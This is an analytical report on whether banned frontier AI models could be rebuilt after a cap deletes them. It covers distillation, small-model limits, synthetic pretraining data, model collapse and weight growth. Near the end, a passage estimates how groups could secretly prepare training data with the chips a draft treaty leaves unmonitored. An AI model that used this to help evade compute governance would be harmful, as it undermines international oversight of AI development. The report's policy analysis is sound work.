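In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run a model that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time, had scored 75 per cent in December 2024.

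Ability per parameter had risen quickly. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 26 per cent on the same test in July 2024, about what guessing would give. Ten months later, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from an updated R1 scored 61. The GPT-4 of June 2023, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so small models may lag further behind the frontier in everyday use than the scores suggest.

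More recent scores make small models look further behind. The company Artificial Analysis combines results from many tests into an Intelligence Index. Its current version includes *agentic* tests, in which a model works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports a score of 20 for three models of about 30 billion parameters. The newest, Inkling 2 Mini, runs on a MacBook. It passes each token through half of its layers three times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) reports a best score of 11 for models that use fewer than 4 billion parameters per token. The table also includes large models for comparison, with October scores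 that Willison collected in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Used per token | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | about 30 billion | 6 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | OpenBMB | 15 billion | 2.8 billion | 11 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 26 billion | 5.4 billion | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
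| Nanbeige4.3-33B | BOSS Zhipin | 33 billion | 33 billion | 20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | | | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | | | 58 |

The best small models therefore score about a third as high as the best large ones. In Epoch AI's data from August 2025, the best small model scored about three-quarters as high as GPT-5 (53 against 69). That data used an earlier version of the index with different tests, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable, and index points don't convert into months. Still, a lag of 6 to 12 months now looks optimistic for agentic work.

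Small models also make up for some of their weakness by generating more tokens. Inkling 2 Mini averages about 152,000 tokens per task on the index, and generating them would cost a rebuilder little.

Inheritance can't explain all of their ability, because developers now train small models on much more text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that recent models had trained on about 20 times as much text per parameter as the scaling research of 2022 recommended, which would be around 400 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model like Qwen3.8 27B would train on about 11 trillion tokens and need 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is only a rough guess at how much compute Alibaba used, but it is nearly half of R1's training compute and more than the MIRI draft would allow for a new model. Under that draft, someone training a 27-billion-parameter model from scratch would have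 to stop at about 6 trillion tokens and would have no frontier teacher.

Copies of much larger models with published weights would probably survive a cap on size, so the cap may not be the limit that matters in practice. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of these *open-weight* models by finding when a proprietary model first reached the best one's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had private models at those levels earlier, so the real lag could be longer.

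Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking and other cyber skills, it put the lag at six to seven months in October. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions have never been public, which suggests that some of their apparent progress comes from familiarity with the questions. Even so, a rebuilder who kept a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would start with a model at 55 points instead of 20 and have little left to rebuild.

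### What a small model cannot hold

Some of a frontier model's abilities fit into a small network much better than others. A method for solving quadratic equations takes up the same space however many equations the model solves. But each fact needs its own space, because a model can't work out one person's date of birth from another's.

In 2024 Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much knowledge a model can store by training models on invented biographies and measuring how much they could recall. A network stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared around a thousand times in training, and about one bit if each appeared a hundred times. At two bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model holds about 54 billion bits, or just under 7 gigabytes, and a trillion-parameter model holds 37 times as much. The smaller model falls furthest behind on rare knowledge, because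 that knowledge appears in few documents and competes for space with more common facts.

Current models show the same pattern. *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Nanbeige4.3-33B answered 12 per cent of a wide range of factual questions correctly, while Qwen3.8 27B answered 17 per cent. Nanbeige4.3-33B declined 71 per cent of the questions, which suggests that its developers trained it to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a program that declined every question would score zero. Both models scored slightly below that.

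More reasoning ability doesn't seem to fill the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares a larger sibling of Inkling 2 Mini with its predecessor. The overall score rose from 13 to 31, but the share of factual questions answered correctly rose only from 32 to 34 per cent. The new model made far fewer false claims, mostly because it attempted fewer questions.

For a rebuild, the facts that small models lack may be their least serious loss. The frontier model learned those facts from human writing, which will still exist after the model is gone, and a rebuilder has to train the new model on that writing anyway. Missing facts limit the text a small teacher can write and the answers it can check unaided, though it could look things up.

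Long tasks are a worse problem. If a task takes 200 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a teacher that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time will finish 37 per cent of its attempts. A student that is one percentage point worse at each step will finish 5 per cent. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so the decline is usually less steep, but the calculation shows how a student can nearly match its teacher on short questions and fall far behind on long ones. R1's smallest student shows a roughly similar pattern, scoring 84 per cent on MATH and 29 per cent on the harder problems of AIME.

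Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out programming tasks through a command line, are similarly spread out. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both score about 66 per cent. Nanbeige4.3-33B scores 30 and Qwen3.8 27B only 6, although these two small models have the same overall index score. The gap between them probably has more to do with what their developers trained them for than with size, so 6 per cent is not the limit for a model of this kind. But no small model in these comparisons scores even half as high as the leaders.

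Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. It also doubts that distillation alone can make a model reason well across many kinds of tasks, which usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning.

### How much did followers owe to their teachers?

Several Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier with much less computing power. American companies accuse them of doing so by distilling American models without permission. Deleting the frontier models would hinder a rebuild much more if these companies relied mainly on distillation than if they relied mainly on their own chips, engineers and published research, which would all survive the deletion.

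In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that Anthropic's figure amounts to 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is small compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but large for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the worked examples DeepSeek used to train R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens.

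CNAS says that even if the three companies had divided the total equally, each share would exceed R1's set by orders of magnitude, but by its own figures an equal share would be only about 8 to 21 times as large. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, reports a very unequal split, with 13 million of the exchanges going to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek collected at most about 4 billion tokens, fewer than it used for R1. Yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China, so Sokhansanj doubts that distillation explains very much. Two facts weaken this inference. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and a few billion well-chosen tokens were enough to train R1's students.

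Three US agencies take the opposite view. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies base this on the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which are good evidence that the companies valued distillation but don't show how much they gained from it.

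Some of the details also fit poorly with such a large role. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but both came out after the original R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Raschka dates Fable 5's public release to around 9 June 2026, and newspapers were writing about Kimi K3 by 23 July. Six weeks is long enough for some post-training, but hardly long enough for a frontier pre-training run as well.

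CNAS makes a more careful case for the importance of distillation. The companies using it are capable and compete fiercely, so it would be surprising if they put so much effort into something that didn't work. Some Chinese researchers have described their own industry as dependent on shortcuts. China also has few firms that sell expert-written training data or practice environments for reinforcement learning, so the data must come from somewhere else.

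CNAS also concedes that nobody can measure the effect directly. An analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Test scores can't clearly show the effect either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, perhaps because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese companies concentrate on whatever earns money.

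Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training but can't reproduce a whole model. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and that other factors matter at least as much, including the companies' own innovations and trade secrets that leak through hacking or when researchers change jobs.

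Moonshot also disputes the charge and attributes Kimi K3's improvement to new designs for the network and the training algorithm. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that outside researchers saw little evidence of distillation and that some pointed to the same innovations.

Kimi K3.1 Pro provided a rough test in October of whether Chinese progress depends on a steady supply of American outputs. Moonshot produced it after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, as the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) observes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, while K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The smaller gap suggests that progress does not depend on a steady supply, although Moonshot may have kept using outputs it had collected earlier. American companies have also hidden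 most of their models' reasoning text for some time to make copying harder, yet open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the frontier.

Epoch AI comes closest to quantifying the effect. It concludes that for a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute, distillation could shrink the gap several-fold but probably not close it. The evidence is patchy. On GPQA Diamond, models distilled from R1 matched models that had used several times more pre-training compute, but on MATH the apparent saving was a factor of hundreds or more, so the result depends heavily on the test. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of several techniques behind that result, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

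Epoch AI is more sceptical about the other explanations for how companies with little compute keep up. It doubts that talent explains it, because good researchers work at both kinds of company and the richer companies can pay more. Copying published ideas helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But companies with more compute also learn from those with less, and companies such as MiniMax still use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be unnecessary if copying were enough. Epoch AI concludes that compute matters most.

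Distillation from a stronger model probably gave the followers a compute multiplier of a few times, mainly for skills that developers add in post-training, and the rest of their progress probably came from their own compute and research. That multiplier is well above the 1.4 that Rawat and colleagues measured for a teacher weaker than its student. A rebuilder could not count on a gain that large, because it depends on having a better model to learn from.

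### What remains when the teacher is gone

The followers could keep querying their teachers throughout training. When a student kept failing at one kind of problem, its developer could generate more examples of it with the teacher, or use the teacher to grade the student's latest attempts. The teachers also kept improving. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

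Once a cap removes the frontier models, a rebuilder has only the small models distilled from them and whatever outputs people have saved. Those outputs may be extensive, since 400 billion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up 1.6 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. The former frontier companies probably hold far more, including reasoning text and graded attempts that customers never saw. These archives will survive the destruction of the weights unless an agreement covers them too.

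An archive contains answers only to questions that someone asked before the deletion. A new model can learn from it how to solve a problem, but not where its own attempt went wrong. Permitted models would have to find those errors, and they can do so only where judging an answer is easier than producing it. CNAS points out that almost any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a programmer has translated a large codebase into another language with every feature intact. Judging work like the second example is close to what frontier models do best and small models do worst.

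This is why the lag of open-weight models isn't simply the time a rebuild would take. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is the gap that would exist if the American frontier slowed down. They separate abilities that Chinese companies could develop with their own chips, people and data from those that depend on American models, hardware or secrets. A lag of three or four months reflects both kinds. Without a frontier to draw on, the followers would have taken longer, by an amount nobody has measured.

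In other respects a rebuilder's task would be easier than the followers' was, because the frontier would no longer advance every few months. The surviving student models are also much better than any model the original builders had when they began. How far these students and the saved archives can replace a live teacher depends first on the quality of the training text they can provide.

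## Training data written by small models

Pre-training takes most of the computation in a rebuild, and copying a small teacher speeds up only the early part of pre-training. A permitted model can also prepare text for the new model to train on. The permitted model's limits matter less in that role, because much of the information in the text can come from other sources.

### Where the information comes from

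Developers use models to make training data in four main ways.

| Method | What the model does | Source of new information |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Turns an existing document into another form, such as questions and answers | The document, plus anything the model adds from memory |
| Textbook-style writing | Explains a topic without a source document | The model's memory |
| Solved problems | Writes problems and solutions, or answers existing questions | A calculation, a program run or another check; without one, nothing new |
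| Filtering and scoring | Decides which existing text to keep | Nothing new |

Suppose a hiker writes in a blog post that tea tastes awful at 4,500 metres because water boils at 85 °C there. A model that turns the post into a maths exercise might write a question about the boiling point at 4,500 metres, given that it falls by 1 °C for every 300 metres. The height and the answer come from the post, but the rate comes from what the model learned in training. If the rate is wrong, a student model trained on the exercise learns the mistake.

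Textbook-style writing relies much more heavily on the generator's memory. Microsoft made it popular with its small Phi models. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the training text for phi-1.5 included roughly 20 billion tokens of it, generated from 20,000 chosen topics. Later tests suggest that the generator's memory adds little. For *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data-curation company DatologyAI trained one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their accuracy over 14 benchmarks. Training on two passes of good web text gave 45.5 per cent. Replacing the second pass with textbook-style text by Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly large model, gave 47.1 per cent, while replacing it with plain summaries of the same web pages by an 8-billion-parameter model gave 46.7 per cent. Small models are also weakest on facts, so a rebuilder has little reason to use them to write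 textbook-style text.

Filtering takes the least compute of the four. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), on a 14-billion-parameter model, describes using a language model to label about a million documents, then training much simpler classifiers to apply the same judgement to the rest of the web. Filtering adds no knowledge of the world to the student's training data, but it removes a lot of junk. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company Pleias and several universities, cites Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that training on seven parts junk to one part useful text cut a network's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20.

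Why rewriting should help is less obvious, since the student could have read the original. DatologyAI's tests suggest several small causes. Summaries pack more information into each token. Rewriting can also supply conversation, which makes up less than 4 per cent of web text, although raising natural conversation to half of the mix improved accuracy only from 43.2 to 44.1 per cent on a slightly different test. New wording is also better than repetition. Abdin and colleagues add that people often write the answer at the top of a solution and leave out the work that led to it. A model's solution usually puts the steps first, and a student that predicts one token at a time can follow them.

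Some of the benefit may come from the generator's own knowledge. In another DatologyAI test, a model continued passages from web pages, and training a student on the continuations worked as well as training it on an equal amount of fresh human writing. But the generator had trained on far more text than the student would, and its continuations could have included some of that material.

### Does a larger model write better data?

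A small model seems good enough for rewriting. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to turn web pages into maths exercises. They mixed the exercises half and half with the original kind of text, trained student models from scratch on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks.

| Student's parameters | Generator: 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
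|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

The smallest generator is clearly too weak. Above a billion parameters, results show no steady trend with generator size. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was 0.2 to 0.5 points. The 27-billion-parameter generator never gave the best result.

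Other experiments put the minimum higher. DatologyAI's student models scored 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 per cent when trained on text from generators of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters respectively. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 generators of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion model consistently beat the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion one and was worse for one style of rewriting. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), text from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was useless and harmed training at larger scales, while going from 8 to 70 billion parameters made little difference. The minimum therefore lies between 1 and 8 billion parameters, depending on the model and the instructions. More elaborate instructions need a more capable generator.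 Niklaus and colleagues got better data from a 4-billion-parameter model than from a 1-billion one when the prompt told the model to adopt an expert's role and plan before rewriting.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to the quality of the training data it writes. DatologyAI compared four generators, and OLMo-2-7B produced the best training data despite having the lowest benchmark scores. Niklaus and colleagues found large differences in data quality even among models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They attribute some of these differences to *template collapse*, in which a generator gives all its outputs the same structure. Of 10,000 exercises written by a Qwen 3 model, 7,619 began with the same heading. The exercises from SmolLM2, the best generator, were much messier, and only 68 per cent of those in a smaller sample had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's output still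 did better, apparently because the text was more varied.

Special training can also make up for size. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a one-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages. They rewarded it for improving the quality of the text, keeping its meaning and structure, and not making it much longer. Their largest student, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 36.7 on a combined measure of 22 tasks, against 35.6 when a Llama model seventy times the rewriter's size did the rewriting without special training, and 35.4 with human text alone. Starting from a stronger 4-billion-parameter rewriter gave 36.3, so ability beyond the minimum again didn't improve the result.

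These results are encouraging for a rebuilder, but the experiments are far smaller than a rebuild. In the comparisons of generator size, the largest student was about six times the size of the smallest adequate generator, whereas a trillion-parameter student would be 125 times the size of an 8-billion-parameter generator. The benchmarks also test reading, general knowledge and common sense, so they are weak evidence of performance on the long technical tasks that set frontier models apart.

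Evidence is mixed on how the benefit changes with the student's size. In the megadocs experiments, a student with 8 billion parameters gained more from rewritten text than one with 1 billion. But Kang and colleagues, extrapolating from students of up to 3 billion parameters, found that larger students tolerated less synthetic text in the mix.

### How much computation rewriting saves

Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models on up to 200 billion tokens. With large amounts of text, models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web pages alone. DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter student matched a model trained on 180 billion tokens of web text after only 23 billion tokens, a compute multiplier of 7.7.

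Both comparisons overstate the method's benefit because they use weak baselines. Kang and colleagues compared it with unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and DatologyAI compared it with RedPajama, a collection with little curation. No frontier developer would train on either as it stands. DatologyAI's advantage fell to 2.7 against Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's dataset of rewritten pages.

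In Yu and Xiong's results, the student did better after 56 billion tokens of mixed text than a model of the same size did after 85 billion tokens of well-filtered human text, so the multiplier was at least 1.5. The model trained on human text had to repeat it about six times, though, and more fresh text would have narrowed the gap. By a rough calculation, the rewriting also took about as much computation as it saved. This would not be a problem in a rebuild, because rewriting takes the same amount of computation however large the student is.

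None of these multipliers shortens a rebuild by the same factor, because the original frontier models had the same advantage. DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rewritten text or gaining from it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the model's training mix, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages.

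The computation used to train a recent frontier model therefore already reflects the benefit of rewritten text. A rebuilder with permitted models could get the same benefit. Without any models, it would have to use filtered human text and more computation, perhaps 1.5 to 3 times as much if the smaller multipliers hold at that scale.

### Solved problems and practice tasks

Rewritten pages mostly teach what people have already written down. To make a model good at solving problems, developers also generate problems with answers. For phi-4, Microsoft produced 50 kinds of synthetic data, about 400 billion tokens in all, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher. One part of the process worked as follows:

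1. Developers collected questions from websites and forums, many without reliable answers.
2. A model answered each question several times.
3. Developers dropped a question if all the answers agreed, since it was too easy, or if none did, since it was too hard or unclear.
4. The most common answer served as the correct one.

Voting helps only where the model is usually right. If it answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the majority of five attempts is right 68 per cent of the time. If it is correct only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, so voting reinforces the mistake. Running a program against tests adds information that the generator did not have, and Microsoft did this for its code data. A student model can learn even more from solutions kept only because a checker accepted them.

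phi-4 overtook its teacher on reasoning, with 56 per cent against 51 on the science questions of GPQA and 80 against 75 on the MATH benchmark. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3 per cent to GPT-4o's 39. GPT-4o was a frontier model at the time, but small models, including R1's 32-billion-parameter student, have since passed it on GPQA. A rebuilder could therefore repeat a phi-4 with permitted teachers. That would still be a long way from rebuilding a frontier model of 2026, and it would depend on human material. Abdin and colleagues found questions written by people much more effective than synthetic ones, and small errors in a source document could badly damage the text derived from it.

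Moonshot AI, a larger developer, used the same methods to train Kimi K2. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot rewrote knowledge-rich text so that the model would see each fact several times in different words. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) describes this as a way to avoid memorizing passages. Maxim AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that, in Moonshot's test, training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave better factual recall than training ten times on the original text.

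Moonshot also generated training data for using software tools. Its pipeline drew on 3,000 real tools and 20,000 invented ones, according to *Kimi K2*, and created simulated agents and tasks to go with them. Generating such data is now common. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) observes that several leading developers describe synthetic data in their technical reports as central to reinforcement learning for agents.

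In *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, the new information in such data comes from running software that a model wrote. The model receives only the name of a field, such as flight booking. It designs a database, fills it with records and writes functions for searching and changing them. Another model can then practise tasks using this software, which responds according to the state of the database. If that model tries to book a full flight, the booking fails, whether or not the model that wrote the software would have predicted it.

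The findings on generator size come from rewriting text, and they may not carry over to designing tasks and tests. Rewording a page requires little understanding of its content, so a weak model can do it. But to design a task that is hard but solvable, and a test that accepts every correct solution, a model needs some of the ability the task is meant to teach.

### Model collapse

Models that keep learning from text written by other models could get worse with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues called this *model collapse*, and their 2024 paper in *Nature* made the worry widely known. They trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and quality fell within a few generations.

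When models are trained on text written by other models, rare knowledge disappears first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions an uncommon disease, and a model has learned that proportion exactly. If it writes a thousand documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a model trained only on those documents would learn nothing about the disease, so its own output would not mention it either. Each generation of models loses a few more rare subjects, words and styles this way.

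In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that this happens because each generation's text replaces everything before it. Real developers add new text to what they have. In the simplest case they analysed, a linear regression, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the second generation's text is only half of the total and the third's only a third, so their errors count for less and less. The total error is then at most the first generation's error multiplied by

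1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

however many generations follow.

Some theorists remained worried, and Kang and colleagues recount one experiment in which replacing just 1 per cent of the training text with synthetic text harmed a very small model. Their own much larger experiments found no such effect for rewritten pages, but synthetic textbook-style text raised the loss in many areas, much as the theory of model collapse predicts. The difference makes sense because a rewritten page keeps the variety of the human original.

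Researchers now mostly ask how much synthetic text to use. Kang and colleagues, who measured loss on human text, got the best results with about 30 per cent. Niklaus and colleagues got theirs with 60 to 80 per cent, but they measured benchmark scores, which reward the question-and-answer formats that rewriting produces. Leaving out human text altogether usually made results worse. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, a model trained only on step-by-step tutorials scored 12.3, while one trained on tutorials mixed with web pages scored 14.3. Accumulating generated text also helps in practice. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that keeping only the latest round of generated text was clearly less useful than keeping every round.

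A rebuilder could avoid model collapse with little trouble by training the new model on human originals as well as rewritten versions. Collapse would be a greater risk if permitted models were trained on one another's textbooks over many years, or if their text filled the web and nobody kept copies of the older pages.

### What it costs to write ten trillion tokens

An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens. Reading source pages of similar length would roughly double this. The total would still be about half a per cent of the computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model on the text. Whether a cap would count the computation used to produce the text depends on the cap's wording.

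The share is much larger when the generator is large or the student is small. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25 per cent as much computation as its pre-training, and calls this a relatively extreme case. phi-4's training took 21 days on 1,920 H100s, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), so generating the data would have taken about five more days on the same cluster. An 8-billion-parameter model could have generated the same number of tokens, 400 billion, with less than 1 per cent of phi-4's pre-training computation, though the data would probably have been worse.

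FLOP counts also make generation look cheaper than it is. A model writes its tokens one after another, which leaves much of the chip idle. Niklaus and colleagues compiled the chip time behind several public datasets:

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 |
| SYNTH | Small models tuned for the purpose | 80 billion | 4,000 |
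| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 |

Students trained on FinePhrase, the researchers' own dataset, did better than students trained on REWIRE, which cost 24 times as much to make. Even so, each chip generating FinePhrase did useful arithmetic at only about a thirtieth of the speed that the MIRI drafters assume for training. If an 8-billion-parameter generator were slower in proportion to its size, it would take about 1.4 million H100-hours to write 10 trillion tokens. The trillion-parameter training run would take about 17 million H100-hours at the drafters' speed, so writing the data would take around 8 per cent as much chip time as the training.

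A state with 100,000 H100s could do that in 14 hours. Someone with the 16 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would need about ten years with the 8-billion-parameter model and a little over two with SmolLM2. A group could prepare a few trillion tokens in secret over that time, and several groups could share the work. They could also do it openly, since rewriting web pages is a normal use of a permitted model.

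### Stored outputs of deleted models

Much of this text already exists. Developers routinely reuse one another's synthetic data, which remains usable even when the model that wrote it is no longer available. Microsoft also trained a smaller model on the data it had made for phi-4, according to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 per cent of which came from datasets published by Nvidia. Those datasets mix filtered human text with synthetic text, and anyone who has downloaded them could use them in a rebuild.

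An archive of text from frontier models would be less valuable than its origin suggests if it consisted of rewritten web pages. A 70-billion-parameter model was no better at rewriting than an 8-billion-parameter one, so permitted models could replace those pages at modest cost. The valuable part of an archive would be material that small models cannot produce: correct solutions to very hard problems, records of long tasks that ended in success, and expert judgements of other models' work.

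Such an archive cannot grow once the models are gone. Even 400 billion tokens, the upper estimate for what Chinese developers collected from Claude, would be only 4 per cent of a 10-trillion-token pre-training run. Developers can train on the same archive repeatedly, as with phi-4, which went through 290 billion tokens of synthetic data almost 14 times. Permitted models could also reword the archive, as Moonshot did with its knowledge-rich text, so that the student would not see identical passages. Neither method adds problems that the frontier model never solved.

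Gains also shrink as more synthetic text of the same kind is added. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) found that gains from generated mathematics text levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. Larger students needed less text to reach their best performance, with a model of 8 billion parameters peaking at 1 trillion tokens and one of 3 billion at 4 trillion. A frontier-sized student would probably stop improving after even fewer tokens.

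It is harder to broaden a synthetic dataset's coverage than to increase its size. Pleias built its SYNTH dataset, about 80 billion tokens, from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a small amount of other material, using small generators that had learned from a frontier model. A student with 600 million parameters came within 5 points of a similar Qwen model on multiple-choice tests after training on far fewer tokens. It did well on subjects that the articles covered but fell well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a model on SYNTH alone, it scored 10.0, while a model trained on a good collection of ordinary web pages scored 13.8.

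An archive of frontier outputs would have the same kind of gaps. It would probably contain a lot of programming and school mathematics but little on subjects that few customers had asked about. It would also become dated as programming tools changed and new research appeared, although permitted models could add newer facts from human writing.

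## Growing a small model into a larger one

A builder can copy a small model's weights into a larger network before training the larger one. The weights hold everything the small model has learned, while synthetic text passes on only what the model can write down. The *growth factor* is the larger model's parameter count divided by the original's, so going from 10 billion parameters to a trillion is a growth factor of 100.

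Researchers have grown neural networks since the 1990s, and a 2015 method called Net2Net brought the idea to modern ones. In 2021 the DeepMind team behind Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, tried out rules of thumb for filling a large model with a smaller one's weights. Yet developers still rarely do this when they train their main models, according to Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*

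### How to fill a larger network

Net2Net copies neurons. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The output is the sum of the hidden values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. To double the hidden layer, the builder copies each neuron and halves its outgoing weight. With an input of 2, the calculation is:

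| | Incoming weights | Hidden values | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3, 1 | 6, 2 | 0.5, 4 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| After | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 2, 2 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 4 + 4 = 11 |

The network now has twice as many weights and gives the same output for every input. But the two copies of each neuron would receive identical updates in training and keep acting as one neuron, so builders usually add a little random noise to make them diverge.

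HyperCloning, a method from Apple, applies the same idea to current language models. In a deep network the layer's inputs double too, so each weight matrix W becomes four blocks of W/2:

[W/2, W/2; W/2, W/2] × [x; x] = [Wx; Wx]

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. In *Scaling Smart*, Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) grew three open models to about three to four times their size. The grown models reached the final accuracy of randomly initialised ones 2.2 to 4 times faster. These figures leave out the training of the original models, which can take a lot of computation. One original model, with a billion parameters, had been trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. That took about three times as much computation as the later training of its 2.9-billion-parameter successor. A rebuilder could ignore that earlier computation too, because the permitted model already exists.

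*Stacking* adds depth instead of width. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and stacking repeats the whole series, so a growth factor of 4 turns eight layers into 32. This changes the model's output, and the loss jumps immediately afterwards. Solar and LLaMA Pro used partial stacking to extend models that others had already published, which is close to what a rebuilder would do.

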